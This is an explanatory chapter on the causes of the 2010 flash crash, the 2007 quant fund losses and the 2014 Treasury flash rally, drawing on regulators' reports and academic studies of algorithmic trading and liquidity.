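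The sell program was still running for most of that recovery. It sold more than half of its contracts after 2:45 and finished at about 2:51. So its sales at that stage were not enough on their own to keep the price down once buyers had returned. Berman gave this timing as one reason it would have been premature to blame the order in May, when the investigators had only price and volume patterns. The CFTC later analyzed second by second how other traders behaved after the order arrived. It found that the effect took several minutes to spread, as those traders bought the contracts and then tried to resell them.

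### The second stage: single stocks and funds

At first it was unclear that the trouble had begun in futures. The E-Mini trades on one exchange, so the CFTC could assemble its order book within weeks. The SEC needed three months because it had to combine records from many stock exchanges, each with its own format. The reconstructed order books showed that shares had suffered a similar loss of liquidity, but later than the E-Mini.

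Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far too fast, since an extreme price can be a sign of faulty data. These pauses began at about 2:45 p.m., and staff at each firm then had to decide whether to start trading again. In interviews with SEC teams that summer, many market makers and other traders said they had been unsure whether the prices on their screens were real. As Berman summarised their position, they could not trade if the data was wrong and did not necessarily want to if it was right.

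Some firms also stayed out because they had reached their limits on losses or stock holdings. Others worried that the exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades. If a market maker had bought shares and resold them, the cancellation of just one of those trades could leave it with a position it did not want. Some feared that there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Market makers responded by offering worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

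Their withdrawal also increased selling on the exchanges. Some market makers normally fill small investors' orders themselves, but that afternoon many of them sent most or all of these orders to the exchanges, including stop-loss orders that the falling prices had triggered.

Few buyers were left even for shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the US. The shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, when almost 500,000 changed hands. Over the following five minutes they rose by more than 25%. Berman pointed out that about $25m of buying at the 23% discount could have met those sales, but the whole market did not supply it.

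Most shares fell far less than this. The CFTC and SEC staffs found in their preliminary work that about 86% of US-listed securities never traded as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. But no genuine offers remained in the worst-affected securities.

### Placeholder quotes and cancelled trades

Exchanges required market makers to keep both a buy and a sell offer in the order book at all times. A market maker who did not want to trade could meet this rule with a placeholder, known as a stub quote, at a price so extreme that nobody would normally accept it. A typical stub quote might offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Some exchanges posted stub quotes automatically for market makers.

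Once the real offers were gone, market orders to sell matched with the placeholder quotes at a cent, and some market orders to buy matched with those near $100,000. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* noted that the SEC approved rules against such quotes that November.

After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed that they would all cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40, according to SEC testimony five days later. The exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. In the preliminary data, a small number of these trades fell outside those twenty minutes.

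| Time of trade (p.m.) | Trades cancelled | Of these, at five cents or less |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:40 | 209 | 148 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 91 | 6 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 11,446 | 5,158 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 4,703 | 1,928 |
| 2:55 to 3:00 | 2,011 | 175 |
| After 3:00 | 2,301 | 1 |

Nearly all the cancelled trades came after 2:45, while the E-Mini was recovering, which supports the investigators' division of the crash into two stages. ETFs accounted for 227 of the 326 securities with cancelled trades, but only about a tenth of all securities that traded. The shares in the cancelled trades would have been worth $212m at their 2:40 prices.

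About 87,000 trades, worth roughly $656m, took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 10% to 60% below the 2:40 level and were not cancelled, because they fell short of the rule's 60% threshold. They included every sale of Procter & Gamble at its low, when the price was down 36%. In smaller incidents, exchanges typically cancelled trades that were 10% to 20% away from the normal price.

### What the investigators concluded

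The investigators treated the sell program as the main factor in the first stage, but not as a sufficient cause. In their account, a large automated sale that ignored price reached a market already short of buyers, and its interaction with other trading programs then used up the remaining liquidity. Their main lesson was that such a sale can trigger extreme price moves when the market is under stress. They also warned that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, took the report to mean that there was "no one culprit".

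In the stock market, 17 high-frequency trading firms accounted for 40% to 50% of trading by value, about the same as on the days before and after. Roughly half of their orders supplied liquidity and half used it up. Like the market as a whole, they became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45. Berman told the hearing that the SEC had no evidence that these firms had set off the wave of selling or done anything to stop it.

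The investigators did not establish whether the crash would have happened without the sell program. Maureen O'Hara, a finance professor on the advisory committee, asked Kirilenko whether the order had caused the crash or only triggered it in a market already under strain. He replied that execution algorithms generally take the market's movements as given, but that this one may have been causing the movements it then reacted to. The staff had found "some evidence that this is what might have happened". When Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, asked how strained the market had been before the order, Kirilenko conceded that it had been quite strained.

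In their joint report, the investigators did not estimate how far prices would have fallen if the company had set a price limit, or had spread the sale over five hours as it had before. They also did not determine whether longer-term buyers stayed away in the final seconds because they were unwilling to buy or because prices were moving too fast for them to act. Economists, exchanges and prosecutors have since disagreed about how much of the crash the sell program explains.

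## 6 May 2010: the dispute over the cause

Economists, exchanges and prosecutors broadly accept the official timeline of the flash crash but disagree about what caused it. The main proposed causes are the mutual fund company's sell program, the high-frequency traders who bought and resold its contracts among themselves, a trader in London who placed orders he meant to cancel, and the data feeds that carried prices to everyone else.

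### The sell program and its defenders

Waddell & Reed, the company behind the sale, defended itself in a statement that May, quoted in the trade publication FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Its managers feared that Europe's debt crisis would reach the US and wanted to reduce their funds' exposure to shares quickly. Their 75,000 contracts made up about 1% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day, and the company believed that the market normally absorbed sales of this size easily. It also pointed out that the E-Mini had rallied during the sale.

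The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), made a similar case the day after the official report came out. It called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice, and noted that other traders could not see the full size of the sale. In the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of all sales.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell whenever trading sped up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the first minute's volume is only 4.5% of the second's. Much of the extra volume was also hot-potato trading, in which contracts changed hands without reaching a lasting buyer.

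The sale is better compared with what short-term traders were willing to hold. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the CFTC's confidential records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May. The market's short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts during those four days, while the program had sold about 35,000 by the time prices hit bottom. Most of the excess went to traders classified in the study as opportunistic, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs buying futures and selling shares.

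In *The Telltale Trade*, the trade-press columnist Daly blamed an unsophisticated "fire-and-forget algorithm" but thought the same thing could have happened to anyone. The company had sold as many contracts before without a crash, but that sale took more than five hours. The case against the program therefore depends as much on the speed of the sale and the state of the market as on the number of contracts sold.

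### When arbitrage stopped

Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller of E-Minis with buyers in the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), who had obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records, argue in a paper also called *The Flash Crash* that this arbitrage broke down, which left the company dependent on the few buyers in the E-Mini order book. They conclude that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for a large seller. Kirilenko and colleagues report that about half of the company's sell orders were limit orders and the other half market orders.

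Menkveld and Yueshen put the breakdown of arbitrage at about 2:44:27 p.m., a minute before the exchange's five-second pause, and say prices did not line up again until 2:53:33. They add in INSEAD Knowledge that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash, but they call their evidence suggestive. Futures had already been falling steeply for over two minutes when arbitrage broke down, so the breakdown cannot explain how the crash began, though it may explain why it went so deep.

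The problem was not simply one of communication either. In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the E-Mini's order book to the millisecond and compared it with Nasdaq's order book for SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund. Until the pause, SPY orders in New Jersey kept responding to price changes in Chicago within about eight milliseconds. The response disappeared after the pause and did not return until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes from 2:46:30, SPY buyers paid more than the futures price, at times by the equivalent of five index points or more.

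A gap like that attracts arbitrageurs, but Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that too few of them could trade on it. Prices ordinarily move up and down, so an arbitrageur can soon reverse each trade. That afternoon prices moved only one way, so firms kept buying futures and selling shares until they reached the position limits agreed with the companies that guaranteed their trades. If so, each firm kept to a sensible limit, but together the limits cut the E-Mini off from buyers in the stock market.

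### High-frequency traders

Before the official report, many people assumed that high-frequency traders had caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders behaved differently that day. The records covered more than 15,000 accounts but did not label them, so the researchers sorted the accounts by how they traded.

An account counted as a short-term intermediary if it met three conditions over 3 to 5 May. It had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its trading volume. Its typical minute-by-minute deviation from that end-of-day position also had to be at most 0.5% of volume. The study called the 16 busiest of these accounts high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, market makers. Because the sorting used only the three earlier days, unusual trading on 6 May could not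 change an account's group.

High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups bought as prices began to fall. The high-frequency traders then cut their holdings before the pause, while the market makers kept theirs until after it.

For every second of trading, the researchers compared the change in each group's holdings with price changes in that second and the twenty before it. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and sell in the same second that they fell. Market makers did the reverse. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed, but the researchers found no significant overall change in the high-frequency traders' pattern.

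High-frequency traders normally traded quite aggressively. On 3 to 5 May, they accounted for 34% of sales made by accepting another trader's standing offer to buy. Their share was 55% in the last 100 contracts before the highest price offered by buyers fell, and 15% in the first 100 afterwards. They were often quick enough to sell to the last buyers at the old price. The researchers compare this to "stale quote sniping", in which a fast trader accepts an offer before its slower owner can update it.

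So these firms could have made the crash worse without changing their behaviour. Selling into small falls may be harmless when buyers soon return, but it may deepen the fall when a huge sale is pushing prices down for minutes. An earlier draft (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The final version makes the narrower claim that their behaviour did not change.

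The study's data also leave out cancelled offers, the main way traders withdraw liquidity, and include only completed trades. High-frequency traders could therefore have traded in their usual pattern while offering much less liquidity. Their share of trading did fall, from 34% to 29%.

### Was the order flow toxic?

Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011) call order flow toxic when market makers are losing money this way without knowing it. Once market makers suspect it, they withdraw to cut their losses, and liquidity disappears.

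The three economists had a measure of toxicity, VPIN, short for Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading. It rests on the idea that informed traders all want to trade in the same direction, so a lopsided market is a dangerous one. Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, set out how the original version works. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, such as 40,000 contracts. All trades in a given minute count as buying if the price rose during that minute and as selling if it fell. If a bucket contains 30,000 contracts of buying and 10,000 of selling, its imbalance is

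(30,000 − 10,000) ÷ 40,000 = 0.5

and VPIN is the average imbalance over a run of recent buckets.

Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN for the E-Mini reached its highest level ever by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the official start of the crash. If that were right, regulators would have had a warning. Andersen and Bondarenko rebuilt the measure from trading records going back to January 2008 and could not confirm the finding. VPIN climbed during the day, from below 0.40 to about 0.53 just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days, or about once a month. It reached its record high only after the crash was over.

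They also argue that the measure rises whenever trading gets busier, whether or not the market is lopsided. Suppose each minute is equally likely to count as buying or selling. At 2,000 contracts a minute, a bucket holds twenty minutes of trading, so buying and selling largely cancel out and the average imbalance is about 0.18. At 10,000 a minute, the bucket holds only four minutes and the average is about 0.38. When a single minute fills the bucket, the imbalance is always 1. The E-Mini traded more than 40,000 contracts in the last fifteen seconds before the pause, so by this arithmetic the measure would reach a record soon afterwards.

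Andersen and Bondarenko removed this effect by replacing the minutes with blocks of equal volume. Higher VPIN was then associated with lower volatility instead of higher. VPIN still rose before the crash but did not reach extreme values.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions they had not drawn. By then they had changed how they sorted trades into buying and selling. Andersen and Bondarenko had tested the newer version too, and found that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days, so it was still not a reliable warning. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they added that VPIN did not improve volatility forecasts once current volume and volatility were known. A later study, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, checked the newer method against a more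 accurate record of who had initiated each trade, and found it inferior to a standard rule based on price changes.

The critics have the stronger argument about the warning. The underlying idea could still be right, since market makers told the SEC that they feared bad news they had not heard. But if they took Waddell & Reed's sale for informed selling, they were mistaken, because the company was acting on a worry about Greece that newspapers had already reported.

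### Navinder Sarao and spoofing

In 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC raised another possible cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. A large fake sell order makes it look as if many people want to sell. If others lower their prices in response, the spoofer can buy cheaply, cancel the fake order and sell once the price recovers.

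According to the charges, as Aldrich and colleagues summarise them, Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh best prices in the order book. These prices were far enough from the best one that buyers were unlikely to reach them. On 6 May the orders totalled between $170m and $200m or more, at one stage made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell, and nearly equalled all the offers to buy.

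Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a British prison. His guilty plea did not establish whether the market would have crashed without his spoofing.

Aldrich and colleagues think it very unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They confirmed that offers to sell far outnumbered offers to buy in the hour before, but only at prices well away from the best one. They then measured how such imbalances affected the price over the next five seconds, using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. Adding 2,400 contracts at the levels Sarao used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The crash was a fall of about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as large. Using a second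 model that followed the effect for two minutes, they again estimated only a tiny fraction of a basis point.

Terry Hendershott, a finance professor and an expert for the government, had found that large imbalances did affect later prices. In the simpler of Aldrich and colleagues' two models, the effect at Sarao's price levels was statistically significant only when they included 6 May. This would be expected if Sarao happened to be spoofing heavily on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons. The government also alleged that he had used the same tactics on at least eleven other days, none of which had a comparable crash.

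These estimates describe the average effect of fake orders, mostly in calm markets, where the feedback ratio was presumably low. An order that has almost no effect in a calm market could matter more in one close to the point where selling triggers more selling. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now disprove that some programs watched for imbalances deep in the order book and left the market because of them. If that happened, they say, any of millions of actions that day could have triggered the crash, and Sarao could not have foreseen that his would.

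CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that it and the regulators had concluded the futures market did not cause the crash. That is a generous reading of the official report, which located the first loss of liquidity in E-Mini futures.

### Late and confusing data

Of the proposed causes, only the data feeds clearly malfunctioned. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by five to twenty seconds or longer. The data company Nanex found that a delay appeared whenever the exchange sent more than about 20 quotes per millisecond into the public feed. A burst of quotes in one stock could therefore delay all the quotes, and Nanex suggested that traders could do this deliberately, a tactic it named quote stuffing. The official investigators accepted that delays had occurred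 but found no evidence that they had triggered the crash.

The exchange later paid $5m to settle an SEC case about the timing of its data feeds. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Pays SEC $5 Million Settlement Over Datafeed Timings* attributed the timing differences between the exchange's private and public feeds partly to a software issue, which the exchange's parent company said it had resolved by 2011.

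Aldrich and colleagues found a separate problem in reports of SPY trades that took place away from the exchanges. From 2:42:45 p.m. some of these reports arrived late, and the delay grew until it reached 90 seconds, the point at which the rules required firms to label them as late. For three and a half minutes, the price of SPY in the public record alternated between its current level and an older, higher one. The researchers counted 878 quarter-second intervals that day in which reported prices differed by more than 50 cents, compared with at most one on any other day in their sample.

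Aldrich and colleagues suggest that high-frequency market makers may have withdrawn because they could not tell which price was real. Futures also kept falling for about 15 seconds after the exchange's pause, and began to rise only when the late reports briefly stopped. If this confusion kept buyers away, the pause deserves less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. Aldrich and colleagues call this interpretation preliminary, and accept that heavy trading may simply have delayed the reports. That explanation fits their timing better, because they date the start of the steep fall to about 2:42, before the reports began to lag.

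### Crashes in simulated markets

Researchers can build an artificial market and vary who takes part, which they cannot do with the real events of 6 May. In an agent-based model, each simulated trader follows a simple rule, and the traders' orders determine prices. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues built one for the E-Mini in 2012 and applied it to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite its simulated data to support how they sorted real accounts.

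Aldrich and colleagues' model has three traders. One represents the ordinary market and buys, sells and posts offers at random, and the other two are fast traders. When the price has fallen by at least two of the smallest possible steps over two periods, a fast trader sells to every buyer at the best buying price, then posts new offers one step lower. Fast traders do the reverse when prices rise. The researchers ran the model 100 times for each mix of traders, with each run representing about 17 minutes, and counted a crash whenever the price moved by more than 5% within about a minute. They then imitated Waddell & Reed's steady selling by raising the chance that an ordinary trade was a sale from 50% to 54% and making a similar change to the standing offers.

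| Activity from ordinary traders | Runs with a crash, no large seller | Runs with a crash, large seller |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

The large seller matters most when ordinary traders are plentiful. When their share is 70%, the seller doubles the number of crashes, so about half of those crashes depended on it. When their share is 10%, most of the crashes would have happened anyway. The fast traders' rule makes this result almost inevitable, because two steps down in price are enough to start them selling to each other, and the researchers do not present the rule as an accurate description of real firms. These factors are enough to cause a crash in the model, but that does not establish that they caused the one in 2010.

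Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, describes a Bank of England model in which fast traders cause flash crashes by withdrawing when prices become volatile. In Novotny's own model, withdrawal by market makers thins the order book but does not start a crisis by itself. A crisis requires a combination of traders who follow the recent trend, borrowers who face forced liquidation, and standing offers that no longer reflect what the asset is worth.

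The third of these matters most. Novotny's background traders post their offers around a reference price:

reference price = φ × (true value) + (1 − φ) × (current price)

When φ is 1, they always return to the true value, so when the price falls, buyers who think the asset is cheap soon step in. When φ is 0, they follow the price. With φ at 1, even borrowers holding assets worth eight times their own money caused no trouble. A burst of outside selling forced 89 liquidations, but none came after the selling ended, and the price recovered. With φ at 0 and the same borrowing, the market collapsed without any outside push, and one side of the order book was empty 66% of the time.

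The model was not built to match 6 May, and forced liquidation plays little part in accounts of that day, but the recovery in 2010 looks more like the run with outside selling and a φ of 1 than like the collapse. Enough investors still had a view of what US companies were worth, and they bought once they had time. For a few minutes they were too few or too slow, and the fast traders who remained relied on recent prices.

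### Applying the replacement test

The sell program ran as written, so a bug-free copy following the same instruction would have had the same effect. In the first sense of competence, the crash therefore came from the interaction of working systems.

The conclusion changes if the program is replaced with one that would have served its owner better. At the pace of the company's earlier sale, the replacement would have sold no more than about 250 contracts a minute, or 3,250 by 2:45 instead of 35,000. Short-term traders could have held that many. In those minutes, other longer-term sellers sold about 45,000 contracts and longer-term buyers bought about 50,000, so without the program there would have been no excess selling to absorb. This assumes that everyone else would have traded the same amounts, but some of those buyers and sellers probably traded only because prices fell.

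A comparison with 9 August 2011 is also some evidence that the program contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues chose that day because the market was under similar stress and the exchange handled a record number of messages, yet trading stayed orderly. Regulators had changed some rules by then, and one orderly day proves little, but it suggests that market stress alone was not enough to cause the crash.

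Waddell & Reed presumably wanted a reasonable price as well as a quick sale. The program sold quickly, but more than half of the contracts sold after 2:45, when the market was at or recovering from its low. A price limit would have spared the funds the worst of those sales, though it would also have left them exposed for longer. On balance, the crash probably depended on a poor choice of settings, which makes it a component fault in the second sense. A program competent in the third sense, which allows for its effect on other traders, would also have slowed down as the order book emptied.

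The test is hard to apply to Sarao's program because it did exactly what he wanted, and improving it for his purposes would only have made the fake orders more convincing. It is more useful to ask whether the crash would have happened if he had stayed out of the market, and based on Aldrich and colleagues' evidence, it very probably would have.

The high-frequency traders were competent in the first two senses, at least by their own standards. They kept their positions small and sold what they could not hold. Replacing them with faster firms of the same kind would not have helped. To be competent in the third sense, the 16 firms would have had to absorb a gap of about 30,000 contracts, or roughly 1,900 each, worth about $100m per firm. At their joint limit they held an average of 250. Prices recovered within minutes, so firms that bought near the bottom and waited would have made money. A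 firm that was only better at predicting the next second would have sold sooner, but one that could foresee the recovery would have bought out of self-interest and calmed the market.

Accurate data feeds would probably not have prevented the fall in futures, which began before the delays that Aldrich and colleagues found and before the trouble with New York's public quotes. Their effect on the second stage is less certain, because some of the share prices that market makers distrusted were out of date. If the feeds had worked, more of these firms might have kept trading, and fewer small investors might have sold at a fraction of the 2:40 price.

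## Crashes without a known faulty program: quant funds in 2007 and US Treasuries in 2014

In the crash of 6 May 2010, the result of the replacement test depended on one sell program with badly chosen settings. Two other episodes have no known program of this kind. In August 2007, hedge funds that chose their shares by computer lost money together for three days and recovered much of it on the fourth. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within twelve minutes. Skilled firms' systems appear to have run as designed both times, though the evidence is much weaker for 2007.

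### The quant losses of August 2007

Quantitative (quant) funds use statistical models to pick hundreds of shares to hold and hundreds to sell short. Selling short means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. Traders call a fund market-neutral if it holds and shorts equal amounts, because its gains and losses should roughly cancel out when share prices rise or fall together.

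From Tuesday 7 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost heavily, even though the S&P 500 rose that day and the next. The press reported the following week that they had lost 5% to 30% for the month. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would be practically impossible if returns followed a normal distribution.

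Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple fund instead. Each day it bets against the previous day's price moves:

position in a share = −(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

Here N is the number of shares. Suppose three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3%. The average is zero, so the strategy shorts the first share, takes no position in the second and buys an equal dollar amount of the third. If the first then falls 1% and the third rises 1%, the strategy earns 2% of the amount it has on each side.

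This "contrarian" strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction. It resembles market making, since it buys what others have been selling. Its losses are also a useful sign that a fund is closing a large portfolio over several hours or days, because those trades push prices steadily one way.

The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money was invested in the same opportunities. Funds could offset the decline by borrowing. In 1998 the strategy had earned 0.57% a day with $2 of positions, long and short combined, for each dollar of the fund's own capital. Khandani and Lo calculated that matching this return took almost $8 of positions per dollar in 2006 and almost $9 in 2007. They therefore ran the strategy with leverage of 2:1 and 8:1. The last two columns apply the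 8:1 returns to a fund that started with $100m.

| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | Fund that kept its leverage | Fund that halved it after 8 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.4m | $95.4m |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.6m | $84.6m |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.9m | $79.7m |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.6m | $89.2m |

The cautious fund saved almost $5m on Thursday but finished Friday more than $3m behind. A fund that sold everything on Thursday evening would have missed the rebound and lost a quarter of its money.

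### One fund's sales and everyone else's losses

Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund or bank trading desk closed a market-neutral portfolio quickly, which meant selling the shares it held and buying back the ones it had shorted. The shares it sold fell and the ones it bought rose, so any fund with similar positions lost on both. Many of those funds then cut their own positions, a response Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Their trades pushed prices further in the same direction.

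Positions are crowded when many traders hold the same ones and might need to exit them at the same time. Quant funds' positions overlapped because the funds fitted their models to the same price history and found the same patterns, and because many managers used the same commercial risk software. Crowding can cause losses whatever the merits of the strategy. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. If one large investor closed its positions quickly, all the others using the strategy would lose money.

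Three details support the inference. Prices rebounded on 10 August, which would be strange if investors had changed their minds about what the companies were worth. The simulated losses were worst among certain groups of mid-sized companies, over 9% in one group across the three days. Quant funds probably concentrated there, since the largest companies offered them little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk. The timing also fits, because funds had just finished valuing their portfolios for July, a terrible month for investments linked to US mortgages, and shares were among the easiest things to sell to raise cash.

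Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy through August 1998, when Russia's default led to the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and found no sign of stress. By 2007, more funds owned both credit investments and shares, and quant strategies had more money and probably more leverage, so trouble in one market could spread more easily to the other.

All of this evidence is indirect because Khandani and Lo had no brokerage records, trading histories or figures for the leverage that funds actually used. Their 8:1 leverage ratio assumes that funds were trying to keep up with 1998 returns. They cannot name the first seller or determine whether a lender forced the sale or a manager chose to reduce risk, and their method could not detect a software fault at that firm. They say that some people in the industry already know what happened but have good reasons not to disclose it.

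Khandani and Lo's second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), uses records of individual trades. It dates the main sale to Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m., after a smaller 45-minute sale on 1 August. Khandani and Lo also simulated a fast market-making strategy, which lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. They take this as a sign that real market makers suddenly withdrew capital, starting on 8 August. If so, the crowded selling took place when there were fewer buyers than usual.

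### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds known as Treasuries, which trade in the deepest government bond market in the world. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so yields fall when prices rise. At 9:33 a.m. in New York on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury was 2.02%. It fell to 1.86% in just over six minutes and was back at 1.99% five minutes later. The bond's price rose roughly 1.4% and then lost most of that gain. This was the reverse of a flash crash, and many people call it the "flash rally".

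Staff from five agencies wrote the main official account, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They had order and trade records that identified the firms involved, for both Treasuries and Treasury futures, and compared that day with 16 others.

The morning had begun with slightly disappointing figures for US retail sales at 8:30. A surprise of that size would normally lower the ten-year yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Investors were nervous about global growth, and funds that had bet on rising interest rates were closing those bets. This may explain the strong reaction to the figures, but not why prices shot up an hour later and then fell back, when there was no news.

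Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer, did most of the trading. The category overlaps heavily with high-frequency traders, a term the staff avoided because they found it hard to define precisely. Bank dealers, the market's traditional intermediaries, did the second-largest share. The figures for the twelve minutes cover ten-year bonds and futures, while those for the whole day cover several maturities.

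| Share of trading | Whole day | Prices rising, 9:33–9:39 | Prices falling, 9:39–9:45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal trading firms, bonds | over 50% | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Principal trading firms, futures | over 50% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Bank dealers, bonds | 30–40% | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Bank dealers, futures | under 20% | 14.1% | 24.5% |

Trading volume reached six to ten times its usual level, but the order book for the ten-year bond held only about a fifth of its average for that time of day. Principal trading firms and bank dealers had both pulled back. The trading firms made their offers smaller but kept their buying and selling prices close together, while the dealers moved their offers far from the best price and for short periods offered almost no bonds for sale.

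An industry group for high-frequency firms responded that its members had continued to provide liquidity and kept that price gap narrow (*Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility*, Treasury & Risk, 2015). The agencies' data support both claims. However, a narrow gap mainly helps people who trade small amounts. Someone who wanted to trade $100m of ten-year bonds at once, a large but ordinary order, would have had to accept prices far from the best one.

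Principal trading firms also caused much of the pressure on prices. Like market makers, some of their programs sold as the price rose. Others bought, adding to positions they already held. These trades nearly offset each other, so the firms' combined position hardly changed.

### What the investigators ruled out

The Joint Staff Report found no single cause. It also found no exceptionally large trade, which might have pointed to a typing error or a firm in distress. The two notable futures purchases at the start, worth about $300m and $210m, were of a size the market handled regularly. Stop-losses in futures played little part. The earlier large orders mattered mainly because new offers did not fully replace the ones they used up.

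Shortly before prices jumped, a few firms that did very little trading cancelled a huge number of orders far from the current price. The burst of messages briefly slowed the futures exchange, and some programs change what they do when they detect such delays.

The other was self-trading, where the same firm is both buyer and seller. It can happen by accident when a firm runs several programs at once, but it can also be illegal, and the staff took no position on which it was here. Self-trades made up 14.9% of trading in ten-year bonds while prices rose, compared with 5.6% on the comparison days. In futures the figures were 11.5% and 2.7%. The staff could not tell whether the cancellations or the self-trading had contributed to the price moves.

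The turning point is a little clearer. Futures traders could see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the price of 30-year futures rose far enough to bring large sell orders into view, and it immediately began to fall. Most of those orders never traded, so traders or their programs may have reacted just to seeing them.

### Later attempts at an explanation

Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, looked for a connection between the bond move and the stock market, which had opened at 9:30. They counted how often single stocks jumped or fell by at least 0.8% within a second and a half. There were 13 such moves in the three minutes before the bond move, compared with an average of 2.5 and a maximum of five at the same time on the previous ten weekdays. They argue that trading programs detected this instability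 and moved money into Treasuries for safety.

The count is striking, but the same nervousness could have unsettled both markets. A rush into bonds should also have left some group of investors holding many more bonds, but the agencies saw no significant change of that kind in the bond trades they had. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show direct cause and effect.

JPMorgan analysts argued that the trouble in 2014 began in the bond market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan has new theory about what really caused the flash rally* (2016). The most common explanation was that the futures market had seized up first and the trouble had then spread to bonds. The order is difficult to establish because prices in the two markets normally follow each other within about five milliseconds.

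That close connection may have made liquidity look greater than it was. A market maker can post offers in both markets while intending to trade only once, and cancel the second offer when somebody accepts the first. An investor who added up the offers in both markets would therefore have overestimated how much they could trade. An analysis on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that changed and cancelled offers contributed more to this "liquidity mirage" than fast traders racing ahead to buy or sell.

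Five years after the event there was still no accepted single cause, as Liberty Street Economics' *From the Vault* (2019) noted.

### Crowded positions and withdrawn offers

The feedback ratio, b, rose for different reasons in the two episodes. In 2007, crowded positions increased the selling that a fall in price would trigger. In 2014, market makers withdrew their offers, which increased the price impact of each sale.

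Leverage makes crowding worse. Suppose a fund holds $100m of shares long and $100m short, and always keeps the same leverage. A price move then costs it $1m. If the fund has $100m of capital, it has lost 1% of its capital and trims its $200m of positions by $2m. If it has only $25m of capital, it has lost 4% and trims them by $8m. The same price move therefore causes four times as much trading. If b was 0.2 with the lower leverage, it would be 0.8 with the higher, and total selling would rise from 1.25 times the first sale to five times.

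Prices in the Treasury market could swing without traders sharing a losing position. If offers are spread evenly over prices, an ordinary purchase moves the price five times as far when the order book has a fifth of the usual offers. These larger moves give the remaining market makers a reason to offer less. Something similar happened to E-Mini futures in 2010, but it started with a very large seller.

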